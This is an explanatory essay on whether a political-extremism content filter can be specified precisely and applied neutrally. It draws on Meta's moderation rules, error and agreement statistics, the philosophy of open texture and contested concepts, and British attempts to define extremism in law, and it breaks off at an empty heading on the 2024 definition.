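# Can a political-extremism filter be specified precisely, and can it be neutral?

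## What a content filter is and what it would mean to specify one

A content filter is the system of rules, people and software that an online platform uses to decide which posts to remove, limit or label. Platforms filter spam, nudity, threats and many other kinds of content, including political extremism, a loose category that covers terrorist propaganda, organised hatred and praise for political violence. A specification is a set of instructions complete enough that someone who did not write them could build or run the filter. For extremism, the two questions are whether anyone can write instructions that determine whether each post stays up, and whether the resulting filter can treat political sides neutrally.

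A post might begin "The IRA were right to use violence" and go on to blame the brutality of the British government in the 20th century. Several armed groups have used the name Irish Republican Army, and the post doesn't make clear which one the writer meant. One fought the war of 1919 to 1921 that ended British rule in most of Ireland, and the Irish state commemorates it. Another, the Provisional IRA, killed soldiers and civilians over nearly three decades from about 1970. A reader thinking of the war of independence would see an ordinary opinion about history, while one who remembers the bombings would see a defence of terrorism.

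Facebook's internal guide for reviewers, reproduced in its 2021 wording in Prison Legal News' *Facebook Content Violation Policies*, lists the post as an example of what to delete. A similar post, which begins "The IRA were pushed towards violence", stays up because it states a motive as fact without expressing approval. The rule applied because the IRA was on Facebook's list of dangerous organisations, as a spokesperson confirmed in *Revealed*, the 2021 Intercept article that published the list. The company, now called Meta, has since replaced its ban on "praise" with a ban on "glorification" and left more room for social and political discourse, as The Intercept (2023) reported. Meta's current public policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, still counts claiming a moral or political justification for a listed group's violence as glorification, so the post would still be deleted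 if the IRA is still on the list.

### The path of a post through a filter

Large platforms build their filters in roughly the same stages, starting with a public policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. The writers of a policy choose which harms count and what happens in cases of doubt. Meta tells users to make their intent clear when they mention a listed group, and removes the post if they have not. Another company could adopt the same definitions but leave doubtful posts up, and end up with a very different filter.

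Reviewers work from a more detailed internal guide. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a small language model that labels posts, describes such guides as black-and-white codes, since platforms mostly forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion. Whoever writes the guide uses that discretion instead, by deciding where to draw the lines. In its 2021 guide, Facebook let users argue that an accused mass killer had acted in self-defence, but told reviewers to remove "He's a hero for defending himself!" on the grounds that such praise goes beyond discussing a legal defence.

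Labelled examples, which are posts with the correct answer attached, come next. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that policy makers at Meta label a few hundred posts to fix the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. People choose which posts enter the set and settle the disputed ones. The set also goes out of date. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the music platform Spotify, notes that guidelines change and that relabelling the old data is often impractical.

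The examples train a classifier, which is software that gives each post a label or a score for how likely it is to break a rule. Some platforms now skip this training and give a language model the written policy and the post, a method Palla and colleagues call policy-as-prompt. The platform must then choose the wording and layout, since even a formatting change that doesn't affect the meaning can alter the model's decisions.

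Somebody must set a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Liu and colleagues describe choosing it to meet targets for the errors a company will tolerate. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, which it could do without rewording those rules. That December, in a decision on a post about al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, the Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions, wrote that the change led Meta to automatically remove more posts that its software was less sure about.

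Platforms pass the hardest posts to human moderators. One moderator told The Intercept that they have to predict what a quality reviewer or most of their colleagues would decide, because the company compares their decisions. Moderators under this pressure come to agree even when the majority has misread the rule.

Appeal is the last stage, and sometimes the only one at which an error is discovered. In January 2021 an Instagram user called for discussion of the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which Facebook lists as dangerous. Software flagged the post, a moderator removed it and a second moderator agreed. The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* recounts that Facebook discovered its mistake only after the user appealed to the Board. The company had written an exception for this kind of discussion in 2017, then failed to carry it over to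 a new review system in 2018. The public policy had never mentioned the exception, so users could not point out that it was missing. Facebook said it could not feasibly determine how many other posts it had wrongly removed in those three years. The Board also advised the company to remove such errors from its training data where necessary, since a classifier that learned from them would repeat them.

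### Three tests of a specification

A specification is executable if it returns an answer for every post. It is reproducible if different people or machines get the same answer when they apply it, and faithful if that answer matches what the category was meant to cover.

A specification can pass one test and fail another. An instruction to remove every post containing the letters "IRA" is executable and perfectly reproducible, but it would also remove history lessons and American advice on individual retirement accounts, and it would miss any praise that spelled the name out. An instruction to remove every defence of terrorism is closer to the purpose, but the two readers of the Irish post would apply it differently. Agreement does not prove faithfulness either, since both moderators in the Öcalan case gave the same wrong answer.

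Chakrabarti and colleagues aimed only for reproducibility. They call a policy deterministic to the degree that independent readers reach identical conclusions about the same posts, and they asked for an agreement score of at least 0.9 out of 1. They write that whether those conclusions are wise doesn't matter for training their model. To reach that score, they left out any criterion that depended on the truth of a claim or an author's intentions.

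Extremist content is hard to identify without considering the poster's intent. The same photograph of Osama bin Laden can be a news item, a joke or a tribute, depending on what the person posting it had in mind. Facebook's 2021 guide avoided the problem by counting any picture of bin Laden without a caption as praise. Reviewers can apply that rule consistently, but they will sometimes be wrong about the person. Meta's current default of removing posts whose intent is unclear also makes the policy easier to apply, by accepting that some harmless posts will be removed rather than risk leaving extremist ones up.

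### Ways to specify a category

The most familiar way to specify a filter is to define what it covers. Meta, for example, defines a terrorist organisation roughly as a non-state actor that engages in, advocates or substantially supports planned violence that causes or attempts to cause serious harm to civilians or property, to coerce a population or government for a political, religious or ideological aim. A definition covers groups nobody has heard of yet, but someone has to judge what counts as "substantial" support.

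With a list, the reviewer no longer has to make that judgement. Facebook restricts support for the people and groups on its designation list, which held more than 4,000 names in 2021. Nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries cited a US Treasury sanctions list as their source. Looking up a name is quick and reproducible, but someone else has already made the hard decision about who belongs on the list, and the list doesn't specify which sentences about those groups count as glorification.

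Examples can help clarify the sentences in a policy. Meta's policy gives "Hitler did nothing wrong" as a case of glorification and leaves the reader to generalise. *Case as Judge* (2026) builds a whole filter from examples. Twenty senior moderators label a starting library of cases, and a stored case's label counts as a vote on a new post only if the post resembles that case closely enough. Each case has its own cut-off. Majumdar and colleagues compare the choice between instructions and examples to the choice between codified civil law and common law based on precedent. Using precedents avoids the need for a definition, but the filter then depends on how its builders measure resemblance.

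The remaining way to specify a filter is to name a judge and accept the judge's decisions. The judge might be a panel, a senior reviewer, or a language model that is asked only whether a post is extremist. This method is executable because it always yields a decision, but it specifies little, since anyone who wanted to rebuild the filter would need the same judge. Real policies mix all these methods. The 2021 guide includes definitions, lists, dozens of sample posts, and an instruction to ask another team about some unclear cases.

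Matching files that a platform has already identified is an exact task. Someone decides once that a particular video is forbidden, software computes a digital fingerprint of it, called a hash, and the filter compares every upload with the stored fingerprints. Whether two files are identical can be checked, and any two computers will get the same answer. Palla and colleagues note that small alterations defeat simple versions of the method. A matching fingerprint also cannot distinguish propaganda from a news report that shows the same clip. Judgements about what a post means have no similar check. Liu and colleagues remark that moderation has no "safety compiler", no counterpart to the program that shows a software engineer where the code is wrong.

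### Counting errors

Without such a check, people measure a filter against human labels. A false positive is a permitted post that the filter flags, and a false negative is a forbidden post that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

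Precision and recall have to be read together with the base rate, the share of all posts that break the rule. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rule, and a filter correctly classifies 99% of forbidden posts and 99% of permitted ones. It flags 990 of the 1,000 forbidden posts, a recall of 99%. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted posts, which is 9,990. Only 990 of the 10,980 flagged posts break the rule, so precision is about 9% even though the filter is 99% accurate.

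Unsafe posts are normally rare. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 random posts from Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe, counting every kind of harm. Bluesky's own filter flagged no innocent posts in that sample and caught about one in eight unsafe ones. The best language model they tried caught two thirds of the unsafe posts, and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. These figures are rough because the sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, but they show that the two systems made quite different trade-offs between missing unsafe posts and flagging innocent ones.

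The choice of denominator matters as much. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook was a mistake. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter of 2025. That figure is smaller because it divides the mistakes by everything people posted, which was hundreds of billions of items. For scale, 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates precision by having people label samples of the posts it acted on, and a third reviewer may break the tie when two disagree. Reviewers apply Meta's own policies, so the result measures how well enforcement follows the rules, not whether the rules catch the right things.

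### Measuring agreement

Tie-breakers are necessary because labellers disagree, and raw agreement flatters them when violations are rare. Suppose two judges read the same 100 posts. Each flags 10, and they have 4 of those in common. They agree on these 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, so raw agreement is 88%. Yet two judges who each flagged 10 posts at random would both flag a given post 1% of the time and both pass it 81% of the time, for 82% agreement by luck. Kappa subtracts the luck:

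kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. These judges agree on 88% of the posts but have fewer than half of their flagged posts in common.

The figure also depends heavily on which posts the judges see. When two members of Majumdar's team labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts as safe or unsafe, kappa was 0.813, a high figure. It fell to 0.27 when two of them looked only at posts that two language models had classified differently and judged which classification was better. The larger set included 1,000 posts from verified organisations, none of them unsafe in the final labels. The smaller set contained only hard cases because of how it was selected, and arguments about an extremism filter will mostly concern such cases. In addition, most of Bluesky's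 labels deal with sex, gore and self-harm, and the team itself wants expert judgements for political content.

### Three senses of "neutral"

Neutral wording means a rule names no political side, as in "remove praise for the killing of civilians". Neutral application means the filter treats posts the same way if they differ only in political side. If it removes a sentence praising the IRA's violence, it also removes the same sentence about the Ulster Volunteer Force, a pro-British paramilitary group. Neutral effect means equal results, such as removing the same share of Irish republican posts as unionist posts.

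People who argue about bias often mean different things by it. Facebook's spokesperson was describing the wording of the company's definition of terrorism when he or she told The Intercept that it was "agnostic to religion, region, political outlook, or ideology". Critics in the same article were describing its effect, since only a few dozen of the more than a thousand listed terrorist groups were based in North America or western Europe. Both can be right, because a neutrally worded definition can produce a lopsided list if the groups that meet it are unevenly spread across the world, if the company looks harder in some places than in others, or if it copies names from a government with its own enemies. We can't tell from the tally alone which of these explanations apply.

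Some rules are not even worded neutrally. Meta's policy names white nationalism as a hateful ideology because Meta considers certain beliefs inherently tied to violence, and the 2021 guide expressly allowed praise for other kinds of nationalism.

A filter that makes no mistakes can still fail the test of neutral effect. If 2% of one side's posts break a rule and 1% of the other side's do, the filter removes twice as large a share of the first side's posts. To equalise the shares, its operators would have to remove permitted posts or leave forbidden ones up. Several other measures of fairness also conflict when base rates differ.

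## Philosophical arguments about defining extremism

Three arguments from twentieth-century philosophy suggest that no written definition of extremism could determine in advance how to classify every post. Friedrich Waismann and the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that, for any general word, a case can arise that its users never provided for. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how a rule can determine what to do when people can always interpret it in more than one way. W.B. Gallie argued that people can disagree endlessly about how to use certain words, with respectable reasons on every side.

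### Open texture

Waismann (1945) argued that the way people have used a word can leave unforeseen cases undecided, a feature he called open texture. If a cat grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, past use of the word "cat" wouldn't settle whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people use it in a fluctuating way, which they could fix by agreeing on a more exact rule. "Gold" seems to have an exact definition, but that definition wouldn't settle whether a substance was gold if it passed every chemical test for gold and also emitted a new sort of radiation. People can decide such a case once it turns up, but Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that they can't sharpen the word beforehand because they don't know where the gap will be.

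Hart took up the phrase in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars, buses and motorcycles are clearly covered, but an electric toy car might not be. Hart attributes the doubt to two limits on rule-makers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. The people who wrote the park rule preferred quiet to cars but never weighed quiet against children's play, so whoever decides about the toy car is the first to make that choice.

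Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart borrowed Waismann's phrase "open texture" for a different phenomenon, closer to ordinary vagueness in the law. Ben-Yami (2025) faults Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Neither criticism undermines Hart's point about undecided aims. That point is the one that matters for a filter, because posts that no policy writer imagined are far more common than cases like Waismann's giant cat.

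Extremists also create such cases on purpose. Neo-Nazis change their codes in response to bans, whereas gold stays the same however chemists define it. *How We Should—And Shouldn't—Ban Extremist Speech* (Heinze, 2025) cites a German writer's account that, after teachers learned that "88" stands for "Heil Hitler", pupils wrote "2 × 44" or "87 + 1" on their school bags instead.

Open texture can make a specification fail the first test, that it be executable, because the written rule doesn't settle how to treat some posts. A platform can fill this gap with a default, as Meta does by removing posts whose intent is unclear, but the default makes the filter less faithful. Hart writes that lawmakers who freeze the meaning of a word in this way settle future questions "in advance, but also in the dark", and end up including cases they would have wanted to leave out.

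### Following a rule

Wittgenstein's problem arises even in cases that everybody foresaw. Suppose a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he is carrying on in the same way. He took the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that", which fits every example he had seen. The teacher can clarify the instruction, but the pupil can take the clarification in an unexpected way too. Section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations*, which opens the online discussion *The paradox (formulated by Wittgenstein)*, states the resulting paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action can agree with the rule on some interpretation.

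The argument is a problem for reproducibility because a company can define "glorification", then define the terms in its definition, and two moderators may still understand the last definition differently. Hart similarly observes that the principles judges use to interpret statutes are themselves general rules that need interpreting.

Wittgenstein thought the paradox rested on a misunderstanding. People don't normally interpret a rule before they follow it. They show that they have grasped it by what they do, and nearly everyone who has learned arithmetic writes 1002 after 1000 when adding 2. The paradox is therefore no more an objection to a definition of extremism than to addition. But it does imply that readers will apply a definition consistently only if they share a common training, so the training is part of the specification. Arithmetic teachers everywhere teach the same way of adding,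 whereas people learn what to call extremist from families, newspapers and political parties that disagree. Two companies can each train their moderators to agree with one another and still end up applying the same definition differently.

### Essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) asked why people keep arguing about words such as "art" and "democracy" after they notice that they use them differently. He imagined a bowling championship with no points or judges, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed and another in direction, and each team's supporters call it the true champions. No general principle can decide between them. Gallie still thought the argument could be rational, because a fine display of speed might give a wavering supporter of another team good reason to switch, even if it only impressed her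 friends.

Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, and extremism easily meets three. It has several parts, among them violence, intolerance, hostility to democracy and distance from the mainstream. People can coherently rank those parts differently, and they do. Williford (2019), in *Blurred Lines*, compares three American definitions. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, looks at how far a belief system stands outside those that society broadly accepts. The FBI concentrates on people who encourage, justify or support violence for a cause. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, counts every group that vilifies people for characteristics they can't change. Extremism is also "open" in Gallie's sense, because changing circumstances unpredictably alter what the word covers. In the lecture *Extremism and the Law*, Anderson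 (2019), a British lawyer who used to review the country's terrorism laws, asks who would not be proud to descend from a militant suffragette or a leading figure in the banned African National Congress.

Two more of Gallie's conditions fit only in part. People use Gallie's concepts to credit someone with a valued achievement, while "extremist" is an accusation. One could reply that the real dispute is over what counts as moderate. Anderson describes a 2016 libel case about a Muslim speaker whom the BBC had called extremist, in which the judge defined the extreme as whatever is not moderate. Gallie also requires each side to recognise that others contest its use of the word and to have some appreciation of their criteria. Scholars who compare definitions do this, but the Russian authorities give little sign of it. According to Heinze, they have convicted peaceful opponents of the war in Ukraine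 on charges such as extremism and terrorism.

The last two conditions fit "extremism" badly. One requires all users to acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, as many political movements claim inspiration from the French Revolution. The other requires that their rivalry plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. The people who argue over "extremism" are not trying to carry on anybody's extremism. A shared example of evil might serve as the exemplar instead, but countries remember different evils. Anderson notes that Austria and Belgium have laws against denying the Holocaust, while Lithuania and Poland have laws against approving or denying Soviet crimes. It is also hard to name anything that rivalry over the word has improved. Gallie warned that some contests might produce "savage political cleavages" and not be worth the harm they cause.

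Gallie added those last two conditions to distinguish essentially contested concepts from confused ones, in which a single word covers several ideas that people could separate. By his test, extremism may be merely confused. If so, a filter's designer could drop the word and write separate rules on praise for violence, dehumanising language and so on. If the concept is truly contested, faithfulness is hard to achieve, because people don't agree on what the filter should be faithful to. A filter that matched the FBI's emphasis would leave up posts by peaceful radicals far outside the mainstream, and one built on the Anti-Defamation League's wording might not. The choice of definition also affects neutrality, since some movements have more peaceful radicals than others.

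### Why extremism is harder than other vague categories

The meaning of extremism depends on where the political centre lies, unlike that of spam or nudity, which also have unclear edges. In 1697 Thomas Aikenhead, a twenty-year-old who had mocked Christian doctrine, became the last person in Britain to be executed for blasphemy. Someone who demanded that punishment in Britain today would be far outside the mainstream. Williford observes that any definition written now would reflect the current majority, which may later become the minority. At the law symposium Williford writes about, one participant suggested defining extremism as "an unwillingness to listen to an opposing point of view", which could describe everyone on any given day.

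Intention is also a problem, as the uncaptioned photograph of bin Laden showed. Courts can gather evidence about a speaker. In the BBC case, the judge analysed ten speeches in detail, heard an expert on Islam and relied on the speeches' cumulative effect. A filter that judges each post separately has much less evidence, and some speakers may be extremist only when their statements are taken together.

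People can also use the same words to advocate a view, report it, mock it or condemn it. Heinze's essay prints the slogan "Glory to Hamas!" several times while discussing whether a state should punish its use. An attacker could shout it outside a synagogue, a journalist could quote the attacker, and a comedian could give the line to a foolish character. A filter that checked only the words would treat all four uses the same.

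The deepest difficulty is deciding which violence is legitimate. Heinze notes that liberal democracies let people praise legal violence, such as boxing or national defence. They often let people advocate illegal violence too. In a country that has abolished the death penalty, executing a murderer would be illegal and would violate a fundamental right to life. People call for it after every notorious murder, and prosecutors rarely if ever charge them. Yet these people promote violence that would destroy someone's fundamental rights, which is close to the British government's 2024 definition of extremism.

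Heinze also argues that every political system distinguishes its own legitimate violence from illegitimate violence, so anyone who supports a system tacitly supports the force that maintains it. In a Western country, "Fight for democracy!" sounds ordinary, while "Fight for Islam!" sounds like a threat. A ban on advocating violence may therefore punish people who are open about the force their politics requires and spare people who haven't noticed that their own politics also requires force.

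The death-penalty example is weaker than it looks, because a filter could permit campaigns for hanging, which usually ask parliament to change the law, and still remove calls for a lynching, which is a crime. But this exemption would also protect a politician who proposed a law to kill a minority. Risius, Blasiak and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Matrix of Extremisms and Terrorism (DMET)*, discuss a Ugandan minister who wanted the law to impose death sentences for "grave acts" of homosexuality. To exclude him, whoever writes the exemption must judge which laws a person may decently ask for, which again raises Heinze's question.

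Heinze is not a relativist about political values, and he accepts some regulation. He would protect general extremist remarks to a live audience in a stable democracy, but allow penalties for the same remarks online, which he links more strongly to grievous harm. He cites the killers in Norway, Christchurch and Buffalo, who had all immersed themselves in far-right material on the internet. Since he also holds that "extremism" can have no fixed definition, his argument would justify an online filter without establishing what it should remove.

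### Berger's and Schmid's definitions

According to a 2018 definition by J.M. Berger, which Anderson quotes, extremists believe that they must act with hostility towards an out-group, meaning people outside their own group, and that this need "can never be separated" from whether their own side survives or succeeds. The definition names no ideology, so it would apply equally to a white supremacist and a jihadist.

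Anderson objects that the definition doesn't mention the opinions or values of either group. It covers urban gangs, which few people would call extremist. It also misses forced marriage and female genital mutilation, which many do consider extreme, because families impose them on their own members rather than on an out-group. One could answer that a gang fighting over territory may regard violence as useful without thinking it inseparable from survival, and that a filter for *political* extremism need not cover forced marriage. The first answer defends the definition by relying on the word "never", and the second by narrowing its subject.

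The word "never" narrows Berger's definition in other cases too. A militant suffragette who meant to stop once women had the vote was not an extremist by this definition, because she could imagine her side succeeding and the hostility ending. The post claiming that the IRA were right to use violence probably wouldn't count as extremist either, since it defends past violence and doesn't say that Irish people must always fight the British, but Facebook's guide told reviewers to delete it. Berger's definition also depends on what someone believes, which a moderator has to infer from a sentence or two.

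Alex Schmid, a scholar of terrorism, describes extremists as tending to be anti-democratic, anti-pluralist and authoritarian. In his account, they are intolerant, think in black and white, refuse to compromise and reject the rule of law. They believe that the end justifies the means and will use mass violence against opponents when the opportunity arises. This list gives a moderator more to look for than Berger's single sentence, and it refers to the political values that Anderson found missing.

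Counting traits also invites disagreement about how many are enough. The suffragette broke the law for a cause and would not compromise on it, but she wanted more democracy. A peaceful writer who favours absolute monarchy is anti-democratic and authoritarian, but harms nobody. Judges might count different numbers of traits in either case, and those who agreed on the number might still disagree about whether the person is an extremist. Schmid's traits also describe movements and their members better than they describe single posts. Researchers have since asked language models to apply both definitions.

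### Grading extremism by degrees

Risius and colleagues propose four levels instead of a yes-or-no verdict: partisanship, fringe groups, violent extremism and terrorism. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a body set up by technology companies, published the scheme. Raters look for cues in a group's beliefs, behaviour and relations with other groups. For example, satire and peaceful campaigning belong to the lowest level, and systematic dehumanisation of an out-group marks the step from fringe to violent extremism. The scheme covers right-wing, left-wing, religious, separatist and single-issue causes, so any group could in principle reach any level.

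A scale lets a platform respond in proportion, perhaps by labelling fringe material and removing only the top levels. It can also show whether a group has become more or less extreme over the years. But a platform that removes posts still needs a cut-off, and three boundaries between levels create more room for disagreement than one. The scale still requires judgments about intention, because its definition of dehumanising language depends on whether a reasonable person would conclude that the material was meant to make others see people as less deserving of protection.

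Risius and colleagues treat extremism as deviation from what is normal in a region at a given time. To account for this moving centre, they let platforms "dial down" a cue that is common in mainstream speech there. A group that opposes vaccination might be fringe in one country and ordinary in another. The Ugandan minister's remarks would count as violent extremism by default, but a platform could reclassify them as partisan because mainstream politicians talk that way. The team disagreed about this. Some members would allow the adjustment if platforms made it openly, while the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network, which took part in the work, thinks platforms should avoid it for dehumanising speech anywhere. The scheme usefully makes such decisions visible, but somebody still has to make them.

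### Clear cores and narrower concepts

Hart did much to publicise open texture, but he thought sceptics made too much of it. General words would be useless if they had no plain cases, and everyone would agree that a car is a vehicle. *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* explains that in 1958 he called the doubtful cases "problems of the penumbra". In his later chapter he calls the rule-sceptic a disappointed absolutist, someone who finds that no rule can provide for every case in advance and concludes that there are no rules. He writes, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." If I promise to visit a friend but stay with someone who is dangerously ill instead, I have not shown that promises aren't binding.

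Extremism has clear cases too. A post that urges readers to bomb a particular mosque to drive out Muslims is extremist by every definition above. A filter that removed only such posts would be useful, and borderline cases like the toy car are no objection to it. The reply is weaker when a platform wants to cover more than the clear cases, because many of the disputes are about the rest.

Law also works with vague standards. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care, although nobody could list in advance every precaution a driver might need to take. According to Hart, this works because people share judgements, drawn from common experience, of what is reasonable, and because later courts can treat decisions as precedents. Applying such a standard takes time and a hearing, and people may learn only afterwards that they fell short. Hart contrasts these standards with the rule against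 killing, where one feature nearly always outweighs the others and lawmakers can list the exceptions briefly. Direct incitement resembles killing in this respect, while praise for a rebel army is more like reasonable care, except that people share fewer judgements about it.

A platform needs a rule for what counts as extremism even if a reviewer has the final say. Hart imagines a game in which an official scorer's rulings are final. The scorer can still be wrong, because the scoring rule exists apart from the rulings. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer decides, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Similarly, a platform that defines extremism as whatever its last reviewer removes always gets an answer, but it has no standard by which that answer could be wrong.

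The most practical reply is to stipulate a narrower concept. Shapiro and Roberts point out that we could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, and that lawyers replace the loose word "home" with "domicile" and define it in a statute. Some open texture may remain, but the term is precise enough for its purpose. British law took this approach to extremism, at least until 2019, when Anderson reported that the word did not appear in the statute book. Parliament had instead made particular acts criminal, including disseminating terrorist publications, forcing someone to marry and stirring up racial hatred.

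Stipulating a definition works where people only need a common answer. As Hart remarks, it doesn't matter which side of the road the law tells drivers to use. But people want an extremism filter for a purpose they had before anyone wrote the definition, so a precise rule can fail to serve it. Take the rule "remove any post that urges readers to kill or injure people for a political aim". Risius and colleagues mention pictures of doctors linked to Islamic State helping injured children. The rule would leave these up because they don't call for violence, though they serve the group's cause. It would also leave up much of what the Norway, Christchurch and Buffalo killers read because, as Heinze concedes, a lot of it consisted of abstract conspiracy theories. And it would remove an appeal to join the army of a country under invasion, unless the people writing it added an exception for legitimate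 war and decided which wars qualified.

How much this matters depends on what the platform claims to be doing. With its exception for war, the rule captures incitement to political violence fairly accurately, but it captures extremism much less accurately. Adding clauses on propaganda, conspiracy theories or hatred would bring it closer to extremism, but each would bring back judgements that the narrow wording had avoided.

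## Attempts to write extremism into law and policy

Since 2011, British governments have tried to define extremism in general, beyond the specific crimes Parliament has already defined. Their drafts are useful evidence about filters because the drafters had legal help and years to work, and judges and critics have argued over the wording phrase by phrase.

### Opposition to "British values"

The effort grew out of Prevent, a programme to stop people becoming terrorists that the UK government launched in 2006, after the 2005 London bombings. In *Extremism and the UK Policy Spiral*, the law professor Clive Walker (2024) writes that the early programme had no concept of extremism beyond a plea to observe British values. In 2011 the government turned that plea into a definition of extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values", such as democracy, individual liberty, the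 rule of law, and respect for and tolerance of different faiths and beliefs. The definition also covered calls for the death of British soldiers.

Anderson contrasts the general first part of the definition with the specific second part. A moderator could apply the second part, about soldiers, almost as it stands. To apply the first, the moderator would have to decide what each value requires and when criticism of it becomes opposition. Anderson also notes that the definition is worded neutrally, since it names no ideology.

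Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the wording in 2016. In its report's summary, which appears in Statewatch's *UK*, the committee observed that many people think it right to be intolerant of religious beliefs that justify homophobia or the subservience of women. It asked whether the extremists would then be the people who hold such beliefs or the people who refuse to tolerate them. It also asked whether someone who denounces judges as Islamophobic is undermining the rule of law or exercising free speech. Meanwhile, the Department for Education was telling schools to promote tolerance of "those with" different faiths and beliefs. The government's version lacked the words "those with", so an atheist who ridicules a creed but treats its followers decently would fail it and pass the department's.

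Universities had guidance on which outside speakers to allow, based on the 2011 wording. According to Anderson, the Court of Appeal later read that guidance as covering only extremism that risks drawing people into terrorism, and told the government to rewrite it because it gave too little weight to free speech. The judges made the rule usable by adding a condition about consequences that the definition did not contain.

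Sara Khan, who led the government's Commission for Countering Extremism from 2018, asked the public about the definition in a consultation, and three quarters of respondents called it unhelpful or very unhelpful. She described the results to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in a 2024 session, published as *Government proposals on extremism*. Respondents chose whether to take part, so they were not a representative sample of the country, but Khan heard the same complaint from practitioners.

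### The bills that nobody published

A loose definition of extremism matters more when people can be imprisoned under it. The government announced a Counter-Extremism Bill in May 2015 and a similar bill a year later. It proposed orders to ban extremist groups, stop individuals behaving in extremist ways and close premises that extremists used. A court could have made these orders without a criminal conviction, but breaking one would have been a crime.

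The committee concluded that ministers had given "no impression of having a coherent or sufficiently precise definition" of non-violent extremism (Law & Religion UK, *Joint Committee on Human Rights reports on counter-extremism policies*, 2016). Walker had told the committee that attempts to define extremism with legal precision had failed (University of Leeds, *Professor Emeritus Clive Walker contributes to Parliamentary report on Counter-Extremism*). The committee contrasted the orders with existing ones against domestic violence and female genital mutilation, where the law already defines the forbidden conduct.

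The committee also saw a problem of neutrality. The government assumed that religious conservatism could lead by stages to support for jihadist violence, which the committee thought unproven. If officials used the law mainly against conservative Muslims, they would discriminate, because evangelical Christians and Orthodox Jews may hold similar beliefs. Applying it evenly would avoid this discrimination but wrongly penalise more people, because many members of all these groups have never encouraged violence.

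The government never published the bill, but Anderson saw a version of it. He thought it could have covered huge amounts of legitimate political and religious speech, including criticism of the government. As far as he could see, it would have caught violent racism, campaigns against gay rights, sectarian marches and the sort of insult the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson is known for, such as "a one-eyed Scottish idiot".

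Anderson argues that if the law relied on sensible officials to leave Clarkson alone, citizens would be unable to tell from it whether their conduct was permitted, a danger the Supreme Court had warned of in 2013. He also worried about people the bill did not target. If the state has to find out who is engaged in "extremist activity", or exposed to it, it has a reason to examine the politics of large numbers of law-abiding citizens.

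Khan, who opposed the bill, told the committee that the lawyers could not produce a credible definition "despite having wet towels wrapped around lawyers' heads". The bill's text remains secret, and the best available evidence about it comes from Khan and Anderson, who both opposed it. The government may also have dropped the bill for other reasons. Anderson says that Brexit stopped policy development, and the committee doubted that existing law had any gap for the bill to fill.

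### A judge's indicators and a commission's draft

While the government hesitated, the judge in the 2016 BBC libel case set out ten indicators of Islamist extremism, the last of which was advocating violence. Walker finds some of them very vague, such as a "Manichean" view of the world, which divides it into good and evil. He thinks others are illiberal, such as advocating civil disobedience.

In 2021, Khan and Mark Rowley, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, proposed a definition of "hateful extremism". It covered activity or materials directed at an out-group that an in-group perceives as a threat. The people responsible had to be motivated by a supremacist ideology, or intend to advance one. They also had to be trying to create a climate conducive to hate crime or violence, or to erode or destroy fundamental rights. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, rejected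 this as the basis for a law. Walker quotes the terms Hall found too imprecise: "directed at", "out-group", "perceived as a threat", "in-group", "climate", "conducive" and "erode". The first half of the definition resembles Berger's, so Hall's objection also applies to much of the academic approach.

Khan wants a law because she sees a gap in the existing ones. She told the committee that a person in Britain may praise Thomas Mair, who murdered the MP Jo Cox in 2016, even to children, as long as the speaker doesn't encourage terrorism. The neo-Nazi group Combat 18 was lawful in Britain, although Germany and Canada had banned it. Hall and Anderson believe that Britain already has enough legislation. If Khan is right, though, Parliament could close part of the gap by forbidding praise for convicted terrorists, without using the word "extremism". That narrower rule would bring its own disputes.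 Baroness Kennedy, a member of the committee, pointed out that some Irish republicans regard the Troubles as worthwhile because of the settlement that followed.

### The 2024 definition, clause by clause

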